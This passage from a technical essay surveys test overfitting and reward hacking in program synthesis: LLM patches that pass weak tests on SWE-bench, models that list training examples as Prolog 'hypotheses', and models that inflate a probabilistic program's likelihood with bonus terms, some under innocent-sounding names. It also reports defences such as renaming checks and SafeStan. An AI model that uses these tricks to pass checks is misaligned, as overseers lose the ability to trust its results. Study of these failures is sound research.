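The re-checks come after the search has finished, and most rely on the developers' fix, which doesn't exist when a tool is repairing a new bug. A tool can instead generate its own tests. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how much this helps on 449 tasks, using two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One program wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both using only the issue and the existing code.

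With Claude, 229 patches passed their generated test immediately, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For the other 220, the model could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. The program kept a revision if it raised a score that gave equal weight to whether the test failed on the old code, whether it passed on the new code, and how many of the changed lines it ran. The score did not measure whether old functions still worked. After revision, 22 more patches passed their generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Some revisions also broke correct patches, so the net gain was only five solved tasks.

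In one task, Django displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of the standard JSON format. The revised patch converted the data to JSON and showed a blank placeholder when conversion failed. It passed the generated test, which contained one simple, convertible value. The hidden tests also included a value that JSON cannot represent, which Django should still show in Python's notation.

When the model could not see the generated test and was told only "pass" or "fail", 13 of the 18 patches that passed it still failed the hidden tests. Agents that build whole systems against visible tests have the same problem on a larger scale.

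Tests can also come from the original program. The tool runs the unpatched code on new inputs, records the outputs and requires the patch to reproduce them. In the median example, recording the student's answer of 6 for (6, 2, 8) would be enough to reject the first patch and keep the second. But if the tool picked (9, 1, 5), it would record the faulty function's wrong answer, and the correct patch would fail. Recorded outputs help keep a patch from breaking what already works, but someone still has to decide which of them are part of the bug. That can be a large part of the work, since Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "defects" in GenProg's benchmark were deliberate changes to what the program does.

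A third approach infers contracts, conditions that hold whenever the program runs normally. ClearView, which Qi and colleagues also examined, learns these conditions by observing normal runs. When an attack or error occurs, it searches for a nearby condition that the triggering input violated and adds a patch that acts whenever the violation recurs. It then monitors later runs to check whether the patch stops the failure and preserves normal behaviour.

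A hostile team attacked the Firefox browser through ten security holes. Patches from the repair tool ClearView closed nine, at least four of them correctly, and the patched browsers handled all 57 ordinary web pages that the team tried. This is good evidence that the patches preserved the browser's behaviour, but it covers only crashes and memory errors, and ClearView was not compared with a version that lacked its learned conditions.

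Contracts that programmers write themselves would be more reliable, but few programs have them. Smith and colleagues found that 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian operating system in 2014 used the most popular Python contract library. Formal proofs cover every permitted input, but they too can succeed for the wrong reason.

### Are weak tests to blame?

Much of the evidence supports the view that the tests, rather than the search, were at fault in these cases. Most of GenProg's reported patches passed only because of faulty scripts, and the students, who were told only how many tests their programs passed, overfitted about as much as the tools did. Changing the type of search doesn't remove the problem. Le, Thung and colleagues found in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* that tools that analyze the meaning of the code also overfit.

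Qi and colleagues tested the objection by correcting the scripts, adding tests that exposed each wrong patch, and rerunning GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added tests against those, it produced none. The better tests therefore blocked incorrect patches but did not lead GenProg to a correct one. Having no patch is safer than having one that reopens a security hole, but it leaves the bug unfixed.

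This is probably because GenProg's edits can produce few correct patches. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those were in GenProg's search space. The order of the search also matters. Prophet, which learned from past human fixes to try the most promising patches first, found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, while GenProg found them for 2.

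Ahmed and colleagues also showed the models the benchmark's hidden tests, the best tests available, during revision. Of the patches that passed these tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke functions that the project's older tests covered. The tools had those older tests but had no information about which ones should still pass once the issue was resolved.

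## Language models that list the examples when asked for a general pattern

GenProg's patches could pass the tests by deleting code because the tests left much of the program's behaviour unchecked. A program can also pass by just repeating the expected answers. This defeats the purpose of inductive logic programming, which is to infer a general pattern from examples.

Inductive logic programming synthesizes programs that consist of logical statements. The system receives background facts and labelled examples, then proposes a general pattern, called a hypothesis, that explains the labels and can label new cases. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave tasks of this kind to 14 language models. Some copied out the labels instead of finding a pattern.

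### The train task

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. For each task, a program chooses a hidden pattern, such as "the train has a long car", and generates trains. It labels trains that match the pattern eastbound and the rest westbound. The model sees the cars and the labels, and must write a hypothesis, in the logic programming language Prolog, that separates the two groups.

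In a very small task, train0 has one red car, called car0, and is eastbound. Train1 has one blue car, called car1, and is westbound. Here are three possible answers:

| Answer | Prolog | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| General pattern | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` | A train is eastbound if it has a red car. |
| Listing | `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).` | Train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. |
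| Disguised listing | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0).` | A train is eastbound if it has the car named car0. |

All three get both labels right. If a new train with a red car arrives, only the general pattern predicts that it is eastbound.

On one task, GPT-5-mini listed ten trains, train0 to train9, as eastbound. On another, GPT-5 wrote a single clause that made a train eastbound if it had any one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues find this disguised listing especially worrying because it looks like a valid hypothesis, and they suggest that training may have encouraged models to hide the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model rewrote its listing to fit the benchmark's published prompt, which asks for an answer of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.`

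The plain listing breaks the instruction about form. The disguised listing follows that instruction but ignores the prompt's statement that a train's composition determines its direction. It is also unlikely to be the shortest correct answer, which the prompt asks for.

### Checking the labels, then changing the names

The usual check in inductive logic programming has two parts. Write B for the background facts, H for the hypothesis, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the positive and negative examples. H passes if

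B and H together imply every example in E⁺, and
B and H together imply no example in E⁻.

A listing passes on every task, however complicated the hidden pattern is. It contains every statement in E⁺, so the first condition holds, and Prolog treats anything it can't derive as false, so the second holds too.

Helff and colleagues therefore added a second check. After the model has answered, they rename every train and car and test the same answer again. Properties such as "red" and "short" stay the same. In the small task, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, car0 becomes c1 and car1 becomes c2. Now t1 has the red car c1 and t2 has the blue car c2, and a correct hypothesis must classify t1, but not t2, as eastbound.

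| Answer | Is train0 eastbound? | Is train1 eastbound? | Is t1 eastbound? | Is t2 eastbound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pattern | yes | no | yes | no |
| Listing | yes | no | **no** | no |
| Disguised listing | yes | no | **no** | no |

The general pattern still works because t1 has a red car. The listing fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists, and the disguised listing fails because it refers to car0, which is also gone. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones.

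The new names have to differ enough from the old ones, because a list of the eastbound trains would still pass if the check only exchanged names among those trains.

### How often the models listed the examples

The test set has 1,000 tasks in 20 levels of difficulty, with 250 tasks in each of four tiers. Each model had one attempt at each task. The table shows some of the results. The labels-only column counts shortcut answers as well as real solutions, which gives the score each model would have received without the renaming check.

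| Model | Hardest tier, solved | Hardest tier, labels only | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 68% | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 77% | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 5% | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 0 |

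With the labels-only check, GPT-5-nano would have scored far higher than GPT-5 on the hardest tasks, although it solved only 3% of them. The benchmark's leaderboard gives GPT-5-nano 2% on this tier, so the leaderboard scores evidently exclude the listings.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. None of the eight models they classed as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut, but they had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. About half of the Ministral models' answers were not valid Prolog, which gave those models fewer chances to produce a working shortcut.

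RLVR doesn't always lead to listing. Two Olmo-3 models trained with it produced no shortcuts, while Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortcuts either. GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano both failed nearly all of the hardest tasks, but GPT-4o listed the examples in none of them, while GPT-5-nano did so in 184 of 250.

Among the models that produced shortcuts, harder tasks led to more of them. Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano accounts for almost three quarters of the total, but the trend remains without it, with 4 shortcuts in the easier levels and 128 in the harder ones, according to the paper's detailed table.

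More reasoning effort also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, though the paper's text and table differ by one in a few places. But the extra effort raised the share of the hardest tasks it solved from 8% to 44%, which means much of that effort went into better hypotheses.

These results come from one benchmark about trains, and newer models have since replaced the OpenAI models tested. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, tested three later models, GPT 5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 standard tasks in inductive logic programming. Each model could revise its hypothesis after seeing which examples it got wrong, and all three solved every task. They also solved every task when Benterki and colleagues replaced meaningful words such as "parent" with labels such as "p1", but the average number of attempts rose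 from between 1.4 and 1.7 to between 1.9 and 2.6.

That renaming tests whether a model relies on the meaning of words. It would not detect a model that lists the examples, because the model sees the new words before it answers and could use them in its list. However, long plain listings can't have been common, because the later models' hypotheses averaged fewer than three clauses. This is about the same as the average for Popper, a conventional system that searches for hypotheses with a solver.

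### Two training runs with different checks

The models in the comparison differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with seven billion parameters, on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. One run rewarded answers that passed the labels-only check, and the other rewarded answers that passed after renaming. Everything else was the same. They measured both rewards, on a scale up to 10, throughout both runs.

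In the labels-only run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the labels-only reward kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap between them was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

The usual arithmetic of RLVR helps to explain why a model might start listing on hard tasks. The model writes several answers to the same task, and the training program gives each one an advantage,

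A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of those rewards),

where r is the answer's own reward. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a model writes four answers, and only a listing gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The listing's advantage is about 1.7, and the others each get about −0.6. If one of the others is a correct hypothesis, it gets a reward of 1 as well and has the same advantage as the listing. The reward therefore favours listing over honest attempts mainly on tasks where the honest attempts usually fail.

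This experiment is the best evidence that the choice of check causes the shortcuts, but it included only one run for each check, with one fairly small model. A gap near zero also doesn't mean the model became better at finding patterns, since the gap can be small when both rewards are low.

### Hypotheses that pass both checks

Renaming detects answers that depend on names. Suppose that, in the small task, car0 is also short and car1 is long. "A train is eastbound if it has a short car" gets both labels right, and still does after renaming, because short cars stay short. If the hidden pattern was about red cars, this hypothesis is wrong but passes both checks. The renamed task contains the same information as the original, so it can't be used to choose between two patterns that both fit.

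More trains make such accidents less likely. Suppose each train has some irrelevant property with a probability of one half. The chance that every eastbound train has it and no westbound train does is 1 in 4 with one train of each kind, and about 1 in a million with ten of each. But a hypothesis can combine the colours, lengths and positions of several cars, so a search has many combinations to try, and any of them could fit by accident.

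SLR-Bench prevents this in its five easiest levels, where each eastbound train has a westbound twin that differs only in the facts relevant to the hidden pattern. From level 6 onwards, the benchmark generates the trains independently, so accidental differences can separate eastbound from westbound trains. Most of the shortcuts also came from these levels, so a model that stopped listing examples could still pass there with a wrong hypothesis.

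Benterki and colleagues describe two errors of this kind on a task that involved working out which variables in a program can point to which data. The task had no negative examples, so even a hypothesis that accepted everything would have passed. Popper's answer relied on coincidences in the background facts and would fail on larger programs. GPT 5.4 Pro had a correct hypothesis, but when the system prompted it for a simpler one, it produced an incorrect version that still passed. Renaming objects would probably not have exposed either error.

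A model can also list kinds of things instead of individuals. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, give an example whose intended answer includes "all rodents are mammals". "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" explain the same observations, and renaming individual animals doesn't affect these statements. To score an answer, Sun and Saparov take the average number of times each of its statements helps explain an observation and divide it by the same average for the intended answer. In the example, the intended answer has three statements used nine times in total, and the longer answer has five used ten times, so the longer one scores (10/5)/(9/3), or about 0.67. They found that language models often explained every observation without finding the simplest explanation.

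Testing on new trains would expose many of these errors. A program that encodes the hidden pattern can generate and label any number of trains, and a hypothesis about short cars will soon misclassify one. This is possible in a benchmark, where the pattern is known. Scientists with real data usually don't know the pattern, so renaming is useful despite its limits because it requires no new examples.

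Another option is to forbid the names of trains and cars in the answer. This rules out both kinds of listing shown above, but the accidental patterns remain just as possible.

### How much do wrong rewards matter?

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as a listing. The training experiment suggests that false positives do serious damage, but a study of programming tasks found almost no damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 Python tasks from the public MBPP collection. Each task has about three tests, and an extended version adds about a hundred more. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used the extra ones.

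Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the threshold for harm before the results were known. After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had collected 8.37 percentage points more reward, but they finished 0.20 points behind on held-out tasks. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point threshold. Experiments with two other families of small models gave similar results.

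Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the first family of models and judged 48% to be incorrect programs. The rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as faulty tests or time limits. This analysis was exploratory, and the estimate fell from 69% to 48% as Zhang corrected the classification.

The share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. The models were already making the same mistakes before training. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the models had not converged on one trick. This may be why the damage was so small. Listing the examples works on every train task, but a program that passes three weak tests on one Python task is little help on the next.

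*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found much more damage from errors deliberately put into a verifier for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the result, and its accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

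The number of mistakes a verifier made at the start did not predict how well training worked. In one test, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of that range, so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side. This verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it gave worse results.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these findings by whether a model can learn to produce the error at will. A model can learn to list trains or write "python", but it can't control a random error, and Zhang's models showed no sign of learning to exploit the weak tests. This explanation fits the results but is hard to use in advance. Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by testing 16 answers per task before training (the rank correlation was 0.80), but not how much harm those rewards would do.

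The remedies have also had little testing. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with a correct one. Using the correct verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to prevent the early halt in learning, but preventing the collapse required it every second step. For the train tasks, the renaming check only reruns the same Prolog test with different names, so it takes little enough computation to use on every answer.

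## Probabilistic programs that inflate their own likelihood

In the train tasks, a separate verifier scored each answer. A probabilistic program instead calculates its own score, so a search for high scores can succeed by finding a program that miscalculates its score.

A probabilistic program describes how data might have arisen, including the random parts. One for coin flips might draw the coin's bias at random and then treat each flip as a toss of that coin. Statisticians write such programs in languages like PyMC and Stan, whose software then infers the bias from the flips. In *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write these programs and rewarded it when they gave the data a high probability. Some programs raised their scores without predicting any better, which the researchers call likelihood hacking.

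### Marginal likelihood and the normalisation rule

A probabilistic program has three characteristic operations. It can sample a hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias p. It can observe a data point, which multiplies the running score by that point's probability. In most languages, it can also multiply the score by any number the programmer chooses.

The marginal likelihood of a dataset y, written Z(y), is the probability of y averaged over the hidden values that the program might have drawn. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability p, that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the data are heads, heads, tails. For a given p, the probability of that sequence is p²(1 − p), and averaging over p gives 1/12. A sequence of three heads or three tails has a marginal likelihood of 1/4, and each of the other six possible sequences has 1/12, so the eight probabilities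 total 1.

They have to, because exactly one of the eight sequences will occur. The normalisation rule is

Σ Z(y) = 1, summed over every possible dataset y

with an integral in place of the sum for measurements on a continuous scale. Under this rule, a program can make one dataset more probable only by making others less probable, and so a high Z(y) is evidence of good prediction. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as any departure from a total of 1, whether up or down.

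The rule follows from what "probability" means, and the language model may not be told about it. Karwowski and colleagues print two system prompts for a later experiment, and neither mentions the rule.

### Three ways to break the rule

Programs usually report the natural logarithm of Z(y), which turns multiplication into addition. No sequence of coin flips can have a probability above 1, so a program that follows the rule can't score above 0 on coin-flip data.

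A program can break the rule that probabilities total 1 by adding two distributions without weights. A proper mixture weights them, for instance half and half, so the total stays 1. If a program instead adds two copies of a fair coin's distribution, heads and tails each get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, for a total of 2. The score for one flip rises by log 2, about 0.69, whichever way the coin lands, although the program still treats heads and tails as equally likely.

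Another way to inflate the likelihood is to score the same data point twice, which squares its contribution. The square of a normal density with standard deviation σ integrates to 1/(2σ√π), or about 2.82 when σ is 0.1. The density at the centre of that curve is 3.99, so the second scoring adds 1.38 to the log score. Scoring twice raises the score only where the density exceeds 1. With σ = 1, as in the example that Karwowski and colleagues give, the integral is 0.28 and every score falls. The choice of units alone can determine whether the trick works, because a standard deviation of 10 centimetres is 0.1 in metres and 10 in centimetres. Scoring a coin flip twice never raises the score, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

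The most direct way for a program to inflate its own likelihood is to add an arbitrary bonus to it. A program can do this with `pm.Potential` in PyMC or `target +=` in Stan, and Pyro, WebPPL and other widely used languages have equivalents. These commands exist so that trusted programmers can add legitimate terms that the language lacks.

The table shows what happens to a fair-coin model of three flips.

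| Program | Z for each of the 8 sequences | Total | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/8 | 1 | −2.08 |
| All probabilities doubled | 1/4 | 2 | −1.39 |
| Each flip scored twice | 1/64 | 1/8 | −4.16 |
| Bonus of 9.21 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 7.13 |
| Flips never scored | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Bias computed from the flips themselves | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The last row is for a program that the language model actually wrote. For each flip, it calculated a bias from the result, then used that bias to score the same flip. In exact arithmetic, this gives each observed result a probability of 1, so the program repeats the answer, as the listing of trains does. Its score of 0 is not suspicious in itself, and only the total of 8 reveals the problem.

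### Why held-out data do not expose the failure

Held-out tests catch an overfitted formula because something outside the formula compares its output with the right answer. Here, the evaluator passes the held-out data to the program, which returns its own score. A program that doubles every probability also doubles the probabilities of the held-out data. The program in the last row of the table reads the new flips just as it read the old ones.

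Karwowski and colleagues used held-out data as the reward in a second experiment, on fitting a straight line through points. For each held-out point, they took the difference

log Z(training data and the new point) − log Z(training data)

and averaged the differences. This does defeat the simplest exploit, because a constant bonus appears in both terms and cancels. It doesn't defeat a bonus that grows with each data point. One generated Stan program added the squared distance between the line and every point to its log score, where an honest program would in effect subtract it. The program therefore favoured the lines that fitted worst. It scored 1,841.57 on held-out points, against an average of −2.86. A score that high corresponds to a line that misses the points by about 43 units, since 43² is 1,849, although the random scatter in the data had a standard deviation of only 2.3.

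### The coin-flip experiment

For their main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open language model with four billion parameters, to write PyMC programs that model three coin flips. For each prompt, they drew a bias at random and flipped a coin with that bias three times. The language model wrote 160 programs per prompt and 800 per training step. Each working program's reward was its log marginal likelihood on those flips, capped at 20.

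The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which compares each program's reward with the others in its group, using the same arithmetic as the example of the four answers to a train task. GRPO can strongly reinforce a rare program that earns a high reward. If 159 programs in a group scored −2 and one scored 20, that one would have an advantage of about 12.6 and the others about −0.08 each.

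Because there were only eight possible sequences, Karwowski and colleagues could run a program on all of them and add up the results. They flagged a program if the logarithm of its total was more than 0.05 from zero, which allows totals between about 0.95 and 1.05. They checked 5 to 10 programs every five steps.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Working programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
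| Programs with a `pm.Potential` term | 804 (4.59%) | 606 (3.56%) |
| Programs scoring above 0 | 64 (0.365%) | 42 (0.246%) |
| Programs at the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |
| Highest share flagged in one check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

By step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run broke the rule. The catalogue of exploits includes earlier examples, including one from step 0 that scored 7.62. The first run produced more programs with bonuses and more scores above zero, while the second reached the cap more often, but the counts are too small to support firm conclusions about these differences. The highest shares in the last row are even weaker evidence, because in samples of this size 20% means one program in five or two in ten.

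Every program that scored above 3 contained a bonus term. Some bonuses were constants, such as one of 9.21, which multiplies every probability by about 10,000. Others depended on the coin's bias. One added −10·log(p + 0.000001), which is about 7 for a fair coin and 69 when p is 0.001. Another added 10 if p was close to 0.5 and subtracted 1,000 otherwise. Some bonuses had legitimate-sounding names, such as "regularisation" and "bias_prior". Karwowski and colleagues call this camouflage, but people do write regularisation terms with `pm.Potential`, so the model may have learned the name along with the command.

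One of the highest-scoring programs also scored the flips twice, but this had no effect because the second scoring used a distribution that multiplies the likelihood by exactly 1. All of the inflation came from the bonus.

### Did training make the exploits more common?

The experiment leaves little doubt that a search for high marginal likelihood finds these programs quickly, but it is weaker evidence that training made them more common. Karwowski and colleagues compare the 4.59% and 3.56% with a rate of about 0.6% in seven untrained models (their detailed table gives 0.79%). The seven did not include the model they trained, and the lower rate comes from a classifier for exploits, while the higher rates count every use of `pm.Potential`. At most 106 of those 1,410 programs scored above 0. The percentages are also averages over whole runs, so they can't show a rise during training, and an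 exploit at step 0 suggests that the model could already write such programs.

A broader audit of 961 programs, sampled from six runs without any safeguard, found that 11 (1.1%) actually broke the normalisation rule. That is not far above the rate for the untrained models.

In the straight-line experiment, a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, kept producing exploits over 200 steps without settling on them. Their frequency trended upward, but the trend was statistically compatible with no change. Training instead converged on a small set of ordinary programs, until only about 5% of the programs in a batch were distinct. One of the printed prompts for this experiment included a program that scores the same data twice, labeled a "high-score pattern", so the model had not discovered this exploit itself when it later used it.

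None of this makes the exploits harmless. A search that keeps its best program needs to find only one.

### A language in which the exploits cannot be written

Running a program on every possible dataset is feasible for three flips but not for a hundred, which have about 10³⁰ possible sequences. The 0.05 tolerance is also a weakness, as one generated program contained a bonus just small enough to stay under it.

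Karwowski and colleagues instead restrict the language, which makes the rule a hard constraint at the earliest point where a search can apply one. They start from a small model language and remove whatever allows the total to differ from 1. Three conditions are enough:

1. The program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it. After that, the program may use its value freely.
2. The program may not add arbitrary amounts to the score.
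3. The program may not add distributions together, though it may mix them with weights that total 1.

The "exactly once" in the first condition rules out ignoring a data point as well as scoring it twice. An ignored flip would contribute a factor of 1 for heads and 1 for tails. Since a program may not read a data point before observing it, it can't compute the bias from the flip it is about to score. If the program branches, both branches must observe the same data.

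These conditions apply to a program's text, so a checker can test them without running the program, whereas a contract checked at run time covers only the inputs that occur.

### Why the total stays at one

The proof goes through the ways of building a program in the restricted language and shows that each one preserves the total. The simplest case is a single observation, which contributes one proper distribution, and that totals 1 by definition.

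For two observations, take a program that gives the first flip a 60% chance of heads and the second a 90% chance of matching the first. The four sequences get

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 (heads, heads)
0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 (heads, tails)
0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 (tails, heads)
0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 (tails, tails)

The probabilities of the two sequences that start with heads add up to 0.6, and those of the two that start with tails add up to 0.4. The second observation only divides the probability assigned by the first, so the total is still 1. The same is true of each further observation.

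Hidden quantities don't change this. The total is 1 for each value of the bias, so the average over those values is also 1. A branch also totals 1, because the program takes a weighted average of two parts that each total 1.

Once the rule holds, the score measures what it should. Write h for the real distribution of the data and q for the program's. Then

expected score = Σ h(y)·log h(y) − KL(h‖q)

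The first term depends only on the world, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from h. It is zero only if they are the same. Maximising the expected score on new data therefore means bringing the program's distribution as close as possible to the real one.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the correct model has an expected score of −0.611 per flip and the fair-coin model has −0.693. The gap of 0.082 is the divergence. Doubling the fair-coin model's probabilities raises its expected score to 0, which is higher than the correct model's.

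### SafePyMC and SafeStan

SafePyMC checks a PyMC model after Python has built it and before inference begins. It rejects any model that contains a `pm.Potential` term, uses a custom density, or does not connect its observations to the supplied data. When Karwowski and colleagues tested it on 20 of the exploits they had found and one honest coin model, it rejected all 20 exploits and accepted the honest model.

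This test is limited. The 20 exploiting programs came from the highest-scoring ones, which all used a bonus term, so banning `pm.Potential` was enough to reject them. The test included only one honest model, too few to show much about how often the checker rejects good work. On a larger collection of 37,339 working programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that scored above 0, but this result doesn't show whether it accepted the honest programs. As described, its three checks also seem likely to accept the program that computes the bias from the flips, because that program has no bonus term and observes the supplied data. A complete checker for PyMC is impossible because a Python program can alter its own model while it runs.

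Stan is a more restricted language, and SafeStan, a prototype built into its compiler, follows the conditions of the proof more closely. The user names the data to protect, and each protected variable must appear in exactly one scoring statement and nowhere before it. The compiler also rejects `target +=` and similar commands.

Karwowski and colleagues used SafeStan in the training loop for 12 steps by translating the model's PyMC programs into Stan. Translation failed for 5.2% of the 4,800 programs. Simple pattern checks flagged seven of the rest for added bonuses, and the SafeStan compiler caught one more, which branched on the data. In a separate run of 9,600 programs, another language model, GPT-5.2, acted as judge and flagged five, including the program whose bonus had stayed under the 0.05 limit.

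None of the 638 programs audited from three runs, each with one of the two safeguards, broke the rule. But only 218 of them came from runs with SafeStan. If programs still broke the rule at the 1.1% rate seen without safeguards, a sample of 218 would contain no violations about 8% of the time. So the case for SafeStan rests mainly on the proof. In their abstract, Karwowski and colleagues present the experiments as showing that SafeStan works under optimisation pressure. They are more cautious when discussing these runs, concluding that the safeguards would "likely" suppress the known exploits in a setting where likelihood hacking emerges.

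### Honest models that the restriction forbids

A restricted language is useful only if people can still write the models they need. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models from textbooks, tutorials and model databases. They had a language model try to translate each one into SafeStan, then ran both versions to check whether the results matched.

Only 315 models (27%) were acceptable unchanged. Another 406 needed only mechanical changes, such as reordering statements, which brings the share that was acceptable with at most mechanical changes to 62%. The remaining 442 needed more than mechanical changes.

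The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was a flat prior, which treats every value of a parameter from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible and therefore integrates to infinity. A model with such a prior may still give sensible parameter estimates, but it has no valid marginal likelihood, so the restriction rightly excludes it when models are compared by marginal likelihood. A very wide normal distribution could usually replace the flat prior. Another 40 models mixed distributions by hand with `target +=` because Stan has no command for it, but one could be added safely. With both changes, 79.5% of the models would be compatible, according to Karwowski and colleagues.

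The restriction also excludes legitimate models. Many of these calculate a likelihood that Stan doesn't supply, as in survival studies where some patients outlive the study and researchers know only that they die after it ends. Others use an extra score term to include an expert's knowledge, or let one measurement inform two parts of a model. A human statistician would lose something by giving these up. Karwowski and colleagues accept that loss for programs written under pressure to score highly, because they consider any exception a possible exploit.

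### What a total of one does not guarantee

The proof covers an idealised language with exact numbers and no recursion, but real computers round numbers, and a calculation can overflow. The proof also does not show that the SafeStan compiler implements the conditions correctly.

The proof also applies to the true marginal likelihood, while the training reward was an estimate from 500 random samples, so a program can follow the rule and still score too highly because the estimate is wrong. The errors are small for three coin flips, but more complicated models need rougher approximations, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will tend to keep those with the largest overestimates. Karwowski and colleagues expect exploits of the inference software to be the next problem.

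Even with exact arithmetic, a program that follows the rule can be a bad model. If the training flips were heads, tails, heads, a program can assign each of those results a probability of 1. It observes each flip once and adds no bonus. That sequence gets a probability of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the total is 1 and the score is 0, the best possible. For measurements, the score has no upper limit. A normal curve centred on a remembered value, with a standard deviation of 0.001, has a density of 399 there and a log score of about 6.

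The coin experiment rewarded programs for their score on the training flips, so the restricted language alone would not have stopped a model from memorising them. This is ordinary overfitting, and held-out data expose it, because a model that has memorised one sequence of flips gives any other sequence a probability of zero and a score of minus infinity. Normalisation makes held-out scores trustworthy, but researchers still have to test programs on held-out data to detect the overfitting.

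### Syntactic limits and statistical diagnostics

Other synthesis tools also restrict the text of programs, usually for speed. BART, a constraint solver that Hinnerichs, Swinkels and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints*, removes redundant programs before the search reaches them. It can forbid 1 × x, for instance, because x gives the same result. On some tasks, such constraints eliminated up to 99% of the possible programs.

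BART can also require a program to contain its input. That would exclude a law of gravity written as 0, but not one written as m₁ − m₁, which mentions a mass and is still always zero. A restriction on a program's text guarantees something about its behaviour only if an argument connects the two, as the proof does for normalisation.

In Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic's *REFINESTAT* (2025), a small language model writes a PyMC program while the system checks each statement for errors such as an unknown distribution or a negative variance. The system then runs the program and applies seven diagnostics, most of which test whether the inference software has produced reliable estimates. If the program passes fewer than five, the language model rewrites the prior or the likelihood. Among the programs that pass, the system picks the one it estimates will best predict unseen data.

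These diagnostics catch problems that SafeStan does not check for, such as a properly normalised model that the software can't fit. But they would not detect a likelihood that is twice as large as it should be. Doubling the likelihood everywhere leaves the estimates of the hidden quantities unchanged, so six of the diagnostics give the same result. The seventh checks only whether the predictive score is finite. That score would rise by 0.69 for every observation, so the system would rank the doubled model above the original.

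## Coding agents with a written specification and visible tests

The normalisation rule was implicit, but users of coding agents usually put their rules in writing. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work over many steps. The user gives it a specification in ordinary language and a set of tests, and often judges the result by the tests alone because the agent writes more code than the user has time to read. In this setting, the specification is the rule and the fit is the share of tests the program passes.

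*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured, on 30 large programming tasks, the gap between how well programs fit the visible tests and how well they follow the written specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

### Two sets of tests for one specification

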